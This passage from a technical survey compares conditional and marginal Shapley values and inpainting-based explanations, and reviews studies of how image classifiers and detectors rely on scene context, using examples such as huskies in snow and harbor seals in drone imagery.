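snow = ½·(0.90 − 0.50) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.20 + 0 = 0.20

and the marginal ones are

fur = ½·(1 − 0.50) + ½·(1 − 0.50) = 0.50

snow = ½·(0.50 − 0.50) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0

Each pair adds up to 0.50, the difference between this photograph's output and the average output. But the conditional method gives two fifths of the credit to an input that the model never uses.

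### The case for respecting correlations

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be a good estimate of the model's output, given only the features in S. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows only that a photograph contains snow should guess 0.90 for this model's output, not 0.50. Aas and colleagues warn that treating dependent features as independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In their experiments, modeling the dependence brought the results closer to the true Shapley values. However, "true" here means the conditional values, so the experiments show how to calculate these values but not that explanations should use them.

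Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer evidence that does not depend on this definition. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the points, all 20 features are noisy copies of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the first five features copy the opposite number. A standard outlier detector found all of these outliers. These points are outliers because their first five features disagree with the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest values.

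A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The conditional method made far fewer errors. Marginal draws mix features from points with different hidden numbers, which creates new disagreements. The detector was therefore reacting to outliers that the explanation method had made. This test favors the conditional method, because an outlier here is by definition a broken correlation. Still, the odd labels that image classifiers give to gray-masked photographs show that they have the same weakness.

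Their second argument concerns hidden bias. They trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, with a penalty whenever changing only the person's recorded sex changed the output. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 percent of people and was just as accurate. The marginal method gave sex a value of zero in the new network, while the conditional method gave much the same explanations for both networks.

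The zero is correct in a narrow sense, since changing the sex column no longer affects the output. But other columns reveal a person's sex, and the new network treats men and women almost exactly as the old one did, which an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know.

A third result is harder to assign to one side. For a perfectly accurate model, conditional values measure how well each feature predicts the label. Frye and colleagues checked this with a model that used ten yes-or-no answers from a drug-use survey to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added. The results matched the original model's conditional values. They present this as a strength, but it also means someone could get nearly the same explanation without running the original model.

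### The case for breaking correlations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the conditional method wrongly treats observing an input as equivalent to setting it. Seeing snow in a photograph makes it more likely that the photograph also shows a husky, but painting snow in does not add one. They argue that an explanation should describe what happens when someone sets the model's inputs.

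In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(x₂ = 1) means setting x₂ to 1 and leaving everything else alone. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, so the average output is the marginal average. The only causal assumption here is that a program's inputs determine its output, so the argument holds whether or not snow and huskies are causally connected in the world.

Their main example is the fur-and-snow model with perfect agreement, where the conditional method gives 0.25 to each input although the model uses only one. This is consistent with the rule that a feature that adds nothing gets no credit, because under the conditional definition, snow adds to v by raising the average from 0.50 to 1 when the fur is missing. The rule applies to features that don't affect v, and a feature the model doesn't use can still affect v.

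Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages were the right quantity, and they wrote partly to discourage others from trying to "improve" the approximation. They note that the SHAP software for decision trees has since changed accordingly.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for how much credit an unused feature receives. For a linear model whose two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and whose weights are β₁ and β₂, the conditional value of the second input is

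φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)·(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

This applies to fur and snow if each input is rescaled so that 1 means present and −1 means absent. The correlation is then 0.8, and the model's weights are 0.5 for fur and 0 for snow. Snow gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, as before. An unused input's credit therefore grows in proportion to its correlation with the input the model uses.

Rozenfeld also shows that, with two features, the conditional values are the average of the values under two causal assumptions, that snow causes fur and that fur causes snow. The data cannot show which is true, if either is, but someone who knows the answer can choose a division of credit to match. Bucur (2025) compares three such divisions for a model that uses only one of two related features. Applied to the numbers for fur and snow, they give the following results.

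| Division of credit | Fur | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | 0.50 | 0 |
| Indirect effect split evenly | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Indirect effect credited to its root cause | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The first two rows are the marginal and conditional answers. The last row would make sense if people in a region kept huskies because of the snow.

Marginal averaging may query a model about people who do not exist, such as Rozenfeld's example of a 15-year-old with a driver's license. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation could reduce, but considers the conditional method flawed in principle. That view is reasonable for a small linear model but less convincing for a deep network, where the error from unrealistic inputs can be much larger than the quantity being measured.

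### Choosing by purpose

Suppose fur and snow were either both present or both absent in every photograph. A model that uses only fur and a model that uses only snow would then give identical outputs on the whole dataset. The conditional method explains them identically, with 0.25 for each input, while the marginal method gives all the credit to the feature each model uses. Which method is more useful depends largely on whether the model will ever be applied to a photograph of a husky on a beach. If so, the two models will give different outputs for that photograph, and the conditional explanations would not have revealed this difference in advance.

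Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal values for understanding a particular model and conditional values for using the model to learn about the world.

For the first purpose, they used records from a lending site and trained a linear model to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to the average one at a time to simulate an applicant trying to get a loan. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. The experiment therefore illustrates what marginal values mean but is weak evidence that they are better.

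The second experiment used real gene measurements from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Chen and colleagues first fitted a type of linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so it can easily drop a gene that matters. Conditional values give some credit back to the dropped genes, and ranking the genes by these values recovered more of the 40. Marginal values could also spread the credit when the researchers switched to a linear model that shares its weights among correlated genes.

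They also trained a model, without body mass index as an input, to predict deaths among 25,535 people. The conditional method still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model used. Like Frye and colleagues, they see this as a way to detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature. But they recommend marginal values for most uses of explanations, where the goal is to explain the model itself.

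Conditional values can mislead even when the goal is to learn about the world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives examples with only two features. One problem is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes of the same effect appear related once the effect is taken into account. A feature can then look important only because of what else is known. To correct this, *cc-Shapley* uses knowledge of how the data arose, which cannot be learned from the data alone. An explanation can therefore be true to the data and still be misleading about causes. Freiesleben's dissertation on explainable AI separates the question of whether an explanation is about the model or the thing it models from the question of whether it describes associations or causes.

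In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state how they define a missing feature, because a disagreement between two explanations reveals something about the model only if both measure the same thing. Marginal (interventional) values measure how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a reference value, while conditional values measure how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature. The terms are easy to mix up. The survey itself describes the method of Frye and colleagues as a restricted form of the interventional approach, although their formula is the conditional average.

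### Averaging only over realistic combinations

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws the missing features as the marginal method does, then discards every combination that falls outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = average of [f(x')·1(x' in Z)] / share of the x' that are in Z

Here x' combines the known features with values for the missing ones drawn from their marginal distribution, and 1(x' in Z) is 1 if the combination is realistic and 0 otherwise. A second model trained to recognize unrealistic inputs can supply this value.

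In the fur-and-snow example, the result depends on how Z treats the 10 percent of photographs that show one without the other. If they count as realistic, the method discards nothing and gives the marginal answer, 0.50 for fur and 0 for snow. If they don't, snow can only occur with fur, and the method gives 0.25 to each. This is more credit than the conditional method gives the unused snow, so a threshold-based compromise between the marginal and conditional methods can produce a value outside the range between theirs.

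Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on a model that used only the first of two inputs, whose correlation was 0.85. The conditional method ranked the unused input above the used one for more than 30 percent of 500 data points, ManifoldShap did so for 4 percent, and the marginal method never did. They then made the model depend on the second input, but only outside a region containing 99.9 percent of the data. The marginal method now ranked the second input higher for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap for about 10 percent. They count the marginal method's result as an error, though someone who expects unusual inputs might consider it a useful warning.

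They also built a deliberately biased classifier from the records of 6,172 criminal defendants. It used only race on realistic inputs and only two made-up columns on unrealistic ones. The marginal method ranked a made-up column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first. However, the same region Z determined both where the classifier switched its behavior and which inputs the explanation excluded, and a real auditor would not know the boundary of Z.

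The method would be difficult to use on photographs. Combining regions from unrelated photographs almost never produces a realistic image, so nearly every draw would be discarded. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the inputs distorts the values most when realistic inputs occupy only a small part of the input space.

### What an inpainter can hide

An inpainter draws its content roughly from the conditional distribution, because it learned from real images what tends to go with the visible part. A fill taken from the same position in another photograph, which Zintgraf and colleagues used for comparison, is closer to a marginal draw. A gray fill replaces the region with one fixed value rather than a draw from either distribution. This breaks the correlation but adds the effects of the gray itself.

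An inpainter that replaces the snow under a husky with new snow hides a classifier's reliance on the snow. Unlike the rose hips in an earlier section, which reappeared because some of their pixels were left over, the snow can return even when none of its pixels remain, because the inpainter can predict it from the dog alone.

The fur-and-snow example shows how severe this problem can be. In the table below, the model uses one cue and ignores the other. The second column shows how far the score falls when an ideal inpainter, which samples exactly from the conditional distribution, replaces only the cue the model uses.

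| How often the cues agree | Fall in score after inpainting the used cue | Conditional Shapley values (used, unused) | Marginal Shapley values (used, unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.255, 0.245 | 0.50, 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0 |

A stronger correlation between an object and its background makes a classifier more likely to rely on the background, but a context-preserving explanation then shows less of that reliance.

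Inpainting one region at a time never gives credit to the unused cue, since the used one is still there. Its only error is giving the used cue too little credit. Masking many regions at once, as LIME does, also gives credit to the unused cue. In copies where only the unused cue is visible, the inpainter restores the used cue from it, and the surrogate model credits the unused cue for the result. With two regions and equal weights for all four copies, LIME's coefficients would be 0.30 and 0.20, the same as the conditional Shapley values.

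Real inpainters can be worse than the ideal one. The ideal inpainter leaves out the snow one time in ten, and averaging over many fills would include those cases. An inpainter that always paints the most likely content would restore the snow every time, so the fall in score would be 0. Agarwal and Nguyen use a single fill per mask, which would usually miss the fills without snow too.

Most people who look at an attribution map want to know whether the classifier uses the snow. For them, a pixel should not lose its attribution because it can be predicted from its neighbors. The inpainting result is correct if the question is instead whether the region with the snow adds information, since it adds none when the rest of the picture already implies the snow.

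Breaking the correlations in images also causes problems. Frye and colleagues explained a network that classifies handwritten digits by replacing some pixels with those of other digits. The network's predictions were sensible only when nearly all the original pixels remained. When the replacements were conditioned on the pixels that were kept, far fewer original pixels were enough, and the strokes of the digit stood out clearly in the attribution maps. Clear strokes make an explanation plausible but do not prove that it is faithful.

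They estimated the conditional values in two ways, by filling in the missing pixels with a generative model and by training a second network to predict the original network's output from the visible pixels alone. They then measured the mean squared difference between each estimate and the original network's output on the complete digit. It was 0.045 when pixels from other digits replaced the missing ones, 0.026 with the generative model and 0.012 with the second network. The conditional average minimizes this error by definition, so the comparison shows which approximation of it is better, but not which average to use. The second network resembles the retrained classifiers in the previous section and can still learn to infer the dog from the snow, although it is trained to imitate the original classifier instead of predicting the correct label.

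### When either of two cues is enough

Removing a cue may change nothing because features are correlated in the data or because the model is redundant, as when a classifier can recognize a dog from either ear. Even a perfect fill does not help with redundancy. Single-region occlusion misses redundancy because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, it measures only one term in the Shapley formula, the one in which every other feature is present.

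Removing both cues together can reveal redundancy. The table shows how far the score falls from 1 under three possible rules, assuming the fill removes each cue completely and adds nothing.

| The model says "husky" if it detects | Fur removed | Snow removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur or snow | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and snow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing both cues together gives the same result for all three, so an investigator also needs to remove each cue separately. Shapley values do not replace this table because they don't distinguish the model that needs either cue from the model that needs both. Measured against a picture with neither cue, each cue's Shapley value is ½ in both models.

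Knowing what to remove together is harder. A picture with 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and the important group may be larger. Random masks cover some of these groups by chance. Alternatively, the correlations can be used to choose the groups. Aas and colleagues cluster dependent features and report one combined value for each cluster. In the fur-and-snow example, this removes the disagreement between the conditional and marginal methods, because both give the pair 0.50.

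*A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (2020) modifies LIME in a similar way. It links related superpixels in a graph and builds its altered copies of the image from cliques, which are sets of superpixels all linked to one another. In tests on Google's Inception network, the explanations matched the classifier better than LIME's and took less time to compute. The benefit presumably depends on which superpixels are linked, since the method won't hide the dog and the snow together if the graph doesn't connect them.

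Removing both features together also makes inpainting more informative. With the fur and the snow both masked, the inpainter cannot use one to restore the other, and in the example with 90 percent agreement the average score falls by 0.50 instead of 0.10. But this drop is the combined effect of the pair and cannot be divided between them. The same problem arises in Ademi and colleagues' imagined dataset of blue-eyed blonds, where hair and eye color always change together.

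Telling two such cues apart requires pictures that contain one without the other. These pictures are rare in the data when the correlation is strong, but they can still look realistic. For example, a photograph of a husky on a beach breaks the correlation between huskies and snow without looking artificial.

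## Measuring how much a classifier relies on scene context

Photographs of objects outside their usual surroundings, like the husky on the beach, are rare, so researchers make their own test images. They remove an object, replace it with another, or move it to a new background, and compare the model's output before and after.

### When context is evidence and when it is a shortcut

Using context is not a mistake in itself. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, cite research showing that context helps people recognize objects faster, for example in low-resolution images. An invented example shows how much weight it deserves. Suppose a small, rounded blur in a photograph could equally well be a computer mouse or a bar of soap, and that a keyboard appears next to mice 20 times as often as next to soap. If the two kinds of evidence are otherwise unrelated,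 they multiply:

odds of a mouse = odds from the object's own pixels × factor from the context

If the pixels fit a mouse and soap equally well, a keyboard in view that multiplies the odds of a mouse by 20 raises its probability to about 95 percent. This is a sensible use of context. In a sharp photograph, the pixels might favor soap by 1,000 to 1. The keyboard should then reduce the odds to 50 to 1 in favor of soap, so a classifier that answers "mouse" gives the keyboard too much weight.

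The right weight for context can also vary by location. In a shop where keyboards are next to soap as often as next to mice, the factor should be 1. A classifier that had learned a factor of 20 would be 95 percent sure that each blur was a mouse, but would be wrong half the time if the shop had equal numbers of mice and bars of soap. Context is legitimate evidence when it resolves a real ambiguity and its relationship to the object holds wherever people will use the classifier. Otherwise it is a shortcut that works on the training data and fails elsewhere.

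An edited image can show how much a classifier relies on context, but judging whether it should requires knowing where the classifier will be used.

### Regions that match objects

Comparing an object with its surroundings requires regions that separate the two. Superpixels often fail to separate them because they follow color and texture, so one superpixel may contain part of a dog and part of the sofa behind it. Semantic segments instead follow the outlines of recognizable things.

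In *Context-based Image Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2021) partly covered each segment of a scene to measure its importance to a scene classifier. They showed non-experts the results as a heatmap with a written justification, or as a map with a bar graph of each segment's importance. In a 50-person user study, these explanations did better than existing gradient-based and masking methods.

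In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) evaluated DSEG-LIME with both a user study and deletion tests. DSEG-LIME is a version of LIME that gets its segments from a large segmentation network, usually the Segment Anything Model (SAM).

1. Let SAM outline everything it can find in the image, and discard segments smaller than 500 pixels.
2. Arrange overlapping segments in a tree, so that a car is above its doors and windshield.
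3. Assign any uncovered pixels to the nearest segment.
4. Run LIME on the largest segments. If the user wants more detail, split the most important ones into their parts and run LIME again.

The test compared SAM with four older image segmentation methods, adjusted to give a similar number of regions. It used 100 images and EfficientNetB4, an ImageNet classifier. Each explanation consisted of up to three regions. The table shows how many predictions changed when those regions were deleted, along with the results of a user study.

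| Source of the regions | Predictions changed by deletion (of 100) | Share of the image deleted | Average user ranking (5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 72 | 17% | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 12% | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 15% | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 44 | 12% | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 12% | 1.99 |

SAM's explanations covered slightly more of the image, but this probably doesn't explain why deleting them changed many more predictions. When Knab and colleagues split the important segments into parts, the explanations still covered 16 percent of the image, yet deleting them changed only 45 predictions. Most of SAM's advantage therefore seems to come from deleting whole objects, which leaves no other part, such as a second ear, for the classifier to recognize. SAM had no such advantage when everything outside the explanation was hidden. The classifier kept its prediction in 77 cases with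 SAM's regions and 79 with watershed's.

In the user study, 87 people ranked the five explanations for each of 20 images. Most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 28 were people near the research group. Participants were asked which images "best explain the concept" the classifier had predicted. SAM's explanation came first in 1,042 of the 1,740 rankings, or 60 percent.

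The question measures plausibility, because a participant who sees the word "airplane" will naturally prefer a neat cutout of the airplane. The task didn't show participants what the classifier had used. The two measures also rank the older methods differently. Watershed's explanations did best of the four on deletion but came third with users.

Knab and colleagues filled deleted whole-object segments with their mean color, which leaves the object's outline visible. They suggest generating the replacement content instead. SAM can also fail to find any useful segments. In a picture of a hermit crab on sand, it returned the whole picture as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare.

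A classifier may not divide a scene the way SAM does. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) takes its regions from the model it explains, CLIP, which matches images to text. Its method, CCI, groups the image patches that CLIP represents similarly. It then blocks the rest of the network's access to one group at a time and measures how far the match between image and text falls. These regions are closer to CLIP's own divisions than SAM's are, but a group may not correspond to anything a person can name.

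### Removing the object or removing its surroundings

Shetty and colleagues developed a test of context that many later ones followed. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines of objects from 80 categories. Their inpainting network, designed for object removal, erased one object at a time, and only objects that covered less than 30 percent of the picture.

For a photograph of a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a monitor, they compared the "mouse" score on two kinds of edited image. One kind lacks the mouse but keeps everything around it (context without object). The other keeps the mouse but lacks the keyboard or the monitor (object without context). A classifier that recognizes mice should give every picture with the mouse at least as high a score as the picture without it:

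s(mouse present, one other object removed) ≥ s(mouse removed)

They counted violations of this rule in two ways. The strict measure counts a photograph if any picture that still contains the mouse has a lower "mouse" score than the picture without it. The mean measure counts a photograph if the average score of the pictures that still contain the mouse is lower. Suppose the score is 3 without the keyboard, 1 without the monitor and 1.5 without the mouse. This is a violation by the strict measure, because 1 is below 1.5, but not by the mean measure, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2.

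Their classifier violated the rule in 34 percent of cases by the strict measure and 24 percent by the mean measure. If its scores responded to the edits at random, the mean measure would be about 50 percent, and the strict measure would be k/(k + 1) for a picture with k other objects to remove, which rises as scenes get more crowded. The classifier was therefore far from ignoring the objects themselves, but it often gave more weight to other objects in the scene.

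The worst results were for objects that seldom appear alone. In one photograph, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed, but only 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed. The mouse classifier was good at ranking pictures with a mouse above pictures without one (its average precision was 0.88 out of 1), but it broke the strict rule about 95 percent of the time. Ordinary test photographs can't reveal this problem, because they contain the same kinds of desk scenes as the training photographs.

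If the inpainter left traces of the mouse, they would keep the "mouse" score high and inflate these rates. Shetty and colleagues enlarged the outlines slightly before filling them, which should reduce this risk. Their stronger evidence comes from retraining the classifier and testing it on unedited photographs.

They retrained it in two ways. One added images from which the inpainter had erased a random object, with the label for that object deleted. The other also penalized the classifier directly for violating the rule, by the amount

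max(0, s(object removed) − lowest s(object present, one other object removed))

The table includes results on UnRel, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual situations. Precision is averaged over classes.

| Training | Strict violations | Mean violations | Precision on COCO | Precision on UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 34% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Random objects removed | 32% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
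| Penalty for violations | 25% | 14% | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The penalty reduced violations most, as expected, because it trains the classifier on the same quantity that the test measures, using the same inpainter. But random removal did better on the real photographs. When Shetty and colleagues trained only on photographs with at least two objects, the penalty did better, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.49 for random removal and 0.46 for the original training. Both kinds of retraining helped with unusual scenes, but a lower violation rate did not reliably predict which would help more.

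They also tested a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. For each pair of objects, they counted how often removing one noticeably changed how accurately the network outlined the other. Removing a plant affected the outline of its pot in 50 percent of cases, which they consider reasonable because an empty pot looks more like a trash can. Removing a car affected the outline of the road in 21 percent of cases and the sidewalk in 22 percent. They classify this dependence as spurious, because a self-driving car that needs other cars to tell the road from the sidewalk would be dangerous.

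Most pairs of objects showed no such effect. Shetty and colleagues argue that flaws in the inpainting would have affected every kind of object, so the removed cars and plants must be responsible. Results on real photographs support this argument for cars. Networks were scored on how accurately they outlined sidewalks, measured as the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. On street scenes without cars, a network retrained on edited images scored 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the original network. On scenes with cars, the retrained network did slightly worse than the original (0.65 against 0.67).

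Removing one object at a time misses context that isn't an object, and the size limit excludes roads and skies. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) instead keep the object and replace everything else with a flat color. They then apply Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game to the surroundings, looking for the smallest part that, when put back, restores the original class score inside the object.

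One network labeled a cow on a road as a horse, and the search identified the road as the reason. With the surroundings blanked out, the network labeled the cow correctly.

Hoyer and colleagues tested the method by training networks on pictures of handwritten digits with a deliberate bias, in which one digit always appeared with a particular texture in the top or bottom half of the background. More than 90 percent of the context that their method highlighted was in the correct half, compared with about 50 percent for three gradient-based methods, which is no better than guessing. This is unusually good evidence of faithfulness because the right answer was known in advance. However, the pictures were simple and gray, and the flat color may disturb a network more in images of real streets.

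### Seals, boats and new backgrounds

The seal study mentioned earlier, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, applied removal, replacement and background swaps to a single detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. A detector learns from labeled boxes that the ice around a seal is not part of the seal. A classifier trained only on whole-image labels doesn't get this information, so the study's findings about context may not apply to classifiers.

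Aghakishiyeva and colleagues trained YOLOv9, a general-purpose detector, on 1,897 drone images of harbor seals in Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used only the 44 of 76 test images in which the detector found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40. They outlined the seals with SAM and made the edits with Stable Diffusion, which they chose over three other inpainters by looking at the results.

| Edit | Result | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
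|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the seal's place with ice or water | Detection ended in 36 of 44 images | The background alone is rarely enough | Whether the detector also needs the background |
| Put a boat in the seal's place | The detector labeled 10 of 20 convincing boats as seals | Other things can pass for a seal | Which shared feature is responsible |
| Keep the seal and replace the background | Detection ended in 42 of 660 images | The usual background is rarely necessary | How the detector does in other places where seals live |

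Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude from the removals that the detector relies on the form of the seals and not on the background. The removals support the claim that it relies on the seals, but they don't rule out reliance on the background, because a detector that needed both a seal and ice would also have lost its detections when the seals disappeared. Removing the whole animal also removes its color, texture and shadow, so the result doesn't show that the detector relies on form in particular.

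The study gives a mean confidence of 0.108 for the eight images in which a detection survived, down from 0.696 before the edit. That can't be the average for those eight, because only detections of at least 0.40 count. It fits an average over all 44 images with a zero for each of the 36 lost detections. The surviving eight would then have averaged

0.108 × 44 / 8 = 0.59

The formula in the study's appendix also averages over all the images, and the reported drop of 0.588 equals 0.696 − 0.108. A confidence of 0.108 would suggest that the detector had almost stopped responding, whereas 0.59 means it still found a seal with nearly its usual confidence.

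One possible reason is that the masks covered only seals detected above the threshold. In some images, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another, which could have brought a previously missed seal above 0.40. This would also be a context effect, since the second seal's pixels hadn't changed.

The boats were harder to generate. In 24 of the 44 attempts, Stable Diffusion erased the seal without adding a boat. Detection ended in 26 attempts, 10 of them with convincing boats, so the other 16 must have had no boat. The 59 percent success rate for replacement therefore includes attempts that only erased the seal. Only the 20 attempts that produced convincing boats can be used to measure how the detector responds to boats.

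Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that boats and seals share textures and contours that the detector uses. The mask may have added to the resemblance, because it followed the seal's outline and the inpainter had to fit a boat inside it. A boat the size and shape of a seal is a harder test than a real boat seen from a drone. Small details of the edits also affected the results, with one replacement giving no detection and a similar-looking one giving a confidence of 0.45. Even so, the misclassified boats are useful for finding pictures to add to the training data.

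For the background swaps, the seals were cut out with a 3-pixel border, softened at the edges, and pasted into 15 generated scenes. The detector lost 6.4 percent of the seals overall, but the rate varied widely between scenes. It was 31.8 percent for the beach scene, 18.2 percent for the rocky scene and 15.9 percent for the winter scene. These three scenes account for 29 of the 42 losses. Their combined loss rate was 22 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the other 12 scenes.

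The true number of missed seals may be higher, because the study counts a seal as missed only when no detection remains anywhere in the image. In cloud and studio scenes, the detector also marked parts of the background as seals, and such a false detection would hide a missed seal.

One of the 15 scenes was a modern office. An image of a seal in an office can look photorealistic, but it is a stress test rather than a plausible input for this detector, because drone surveys don't photograph seals in offices. If the detector still finds the seal, it doesn't need ice to do so, at least when the pasted animal keeps its original lighting and a thin border of its old surroundings. If it had failed, that would have been weak evidence about its performance in Glacier Bay. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues advise caution about the office and city scenes.

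Averaging results across the office and beach backgrounds makes the detector look more dependable than it may be in the field. Seals do lie on beaches and rocks, and these were among the scenes where the detector failed most. The generated beach was also not very realistic, since the prompt asked for a tropical beach with white sand and did not specify a view from above. The training images all showed seals on floating ice, but the project's drones also surveyed sites on land. Photographs from those sites could provide real backgrounds that are new to the detector.

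Experts also compared the original and edited images side by side and judged whether the edits were ecologically plausible and whether they helped explain the detector. The study describes some of their impressions but does not report the number of experts, any ratings or any measure of agreement. Its evidence that the explanations are useful to ecologists is therefore much weaker than its evidence about the detector.

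### Misplaced objects in newer tests

Recent models still have trouble with objects in unexpected places. *ORIC* (2025) tested 18 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and two detectors that accept any object name as a prompt. Even models with top scores on standard tests failed when an object appeared in an unusual setting or was missing from its usual one. In a picture of an office, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the computer mouse but missed a train. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) includes a similar test for segmentation models. It places a skateboarder in a snowy scene and checks whether the model accepts the label "snowboarder".

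It is difficult to make large numbers of pictures that show objects outside their usual context, because inpainters learn which objects and scenes usually go together. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, used Stable Diffusion to replace one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with an object from a randomly chosen category. They found that newer, stronger inpainters did this less well because they tended to generate objects that suited the scene. More realistic inpainting can therefore make it harder to test a classifier on objects outside their usual context.

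Three vision-language models judged whether each new object fitted its scene, based on its location, its size and the other objects present. All three agreed on 73,929 images, of which they judged 64,879 to be out of context. On a sample of 1,000, their verdict matched human judgment 95.1 percent of the time. The dataset is less useful for testing detectors, because Yang and colleagues kept an image only if the detector YOLOv8x could find the new object. This filter would remove the images needed to show that an odd setting prevents detection.

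Some kinds of context are also harder to remove than others. Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros (2025), in *Visual Jenga*, masked a cat on a table and let an inpainter fill the gap many times. It produced a variety of objects. When they masked the table instead, it kept producing tables, because the cat needed something to sit on. They measure this variety as

1 − (average CLIP similarity to the original) × (average DINO similarity to the original)

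where DINO is another network that compares images. A low value means that the inpainter tends to restore what the mask removed.

The measure has been used to decide which objects can be removed from a scene without making it physically impossible. It correctly identified which object to remove first in 91.3 percent of 668 pairs from indoor photographs, although always removing the smaller object was correct in 90.1 percent. Investigators could also use the measure to identify removal tests that are likely to fail because the inpainter will restore the context, as with the snow under the husky.

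Replacing the entire background avoids this problem but makes the results harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, for a total of 33,000 pictures. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

Agarwal and colleagues warn against attributing such a drop entirely to the background. CounterAnimals, an earlier set of animal photographs, has an "easy" part and a "hard" part, the latter meant to contain unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. They used CCI to check whether the evidence for each error was mainly on the animal or in the background. The background was responsible for 6.2 percent of the errors in the easy part and 7.3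 percent in the hard part. As a share of all the photographs, that is 2.0 and 3.4 percent, so the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was a far more common cause of error.

This method probably undercounts the effect of context, so the 15.6 percent of errors it attributed to the background in the 33,000 new pictures may be too low. It detects when the background favors a wrong answer, but misses errors caused by removing a background that favored the right one. Suppose CLIP recognizes jaguars partly by the forest around them. Against a beach, it may call the same animal a cheetah, and the evidence for "cheetah" will be on the animal's coat. The method would classify this as confusion between similar animals, although losing the forest caused the error.

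Shrinking the object increased reliance on context. For one version of CLIP, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 14.2 to 30.5 percent. The invented mouse and soap suggest that this happens because a smaller object provides less evidence, so the same background has more influence on the answer.

Any of these results may depend on the editing tool. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects to compare how people and models describe scenes, addresses this by regenerating all 1,306 altered scenes with a second inpainter of a different type. If a conclusion holds with both inpainters, it is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

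Masks need a similar check. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, looked for signs of the object's class in the background. Many classifiers divide an image into a coarse grid, compute features for each cell, and average them before a final linear step. Because that step is linear, scoring each cell separately and averaging the scores gives the same result:

class score for the image = average of the class scores of its cells

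Each cell shows which class that part of the image supports. Karjauv covered the objects in ImageNet photographs and tested five classifiers. In 24.6 to 37.9 percent of the photographs, depending on the classifier, at least one background cell still indicated the class of the covered object.

The mask itself may have contributed to this result, which otherwise looks like evidence that the background alone can suggest the object. In a photograph of a spider on its web, the cells on the web originally favored "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a mask, some of them switched to "garden spider". When a generative model removed the spider instead, the cells still favored "spider web". Karjauv then placed the same mask on the picture without the spider, and some cells switched to "garden spider" again. The mask had caused this change, since there was no spider left to hide. One photograph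 can't show how much of the 24.6 to 37.9 percent comes from masking, but the same comparison would be easy to run on the rest.

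## Whether plausible inputs produce more accurate explanations

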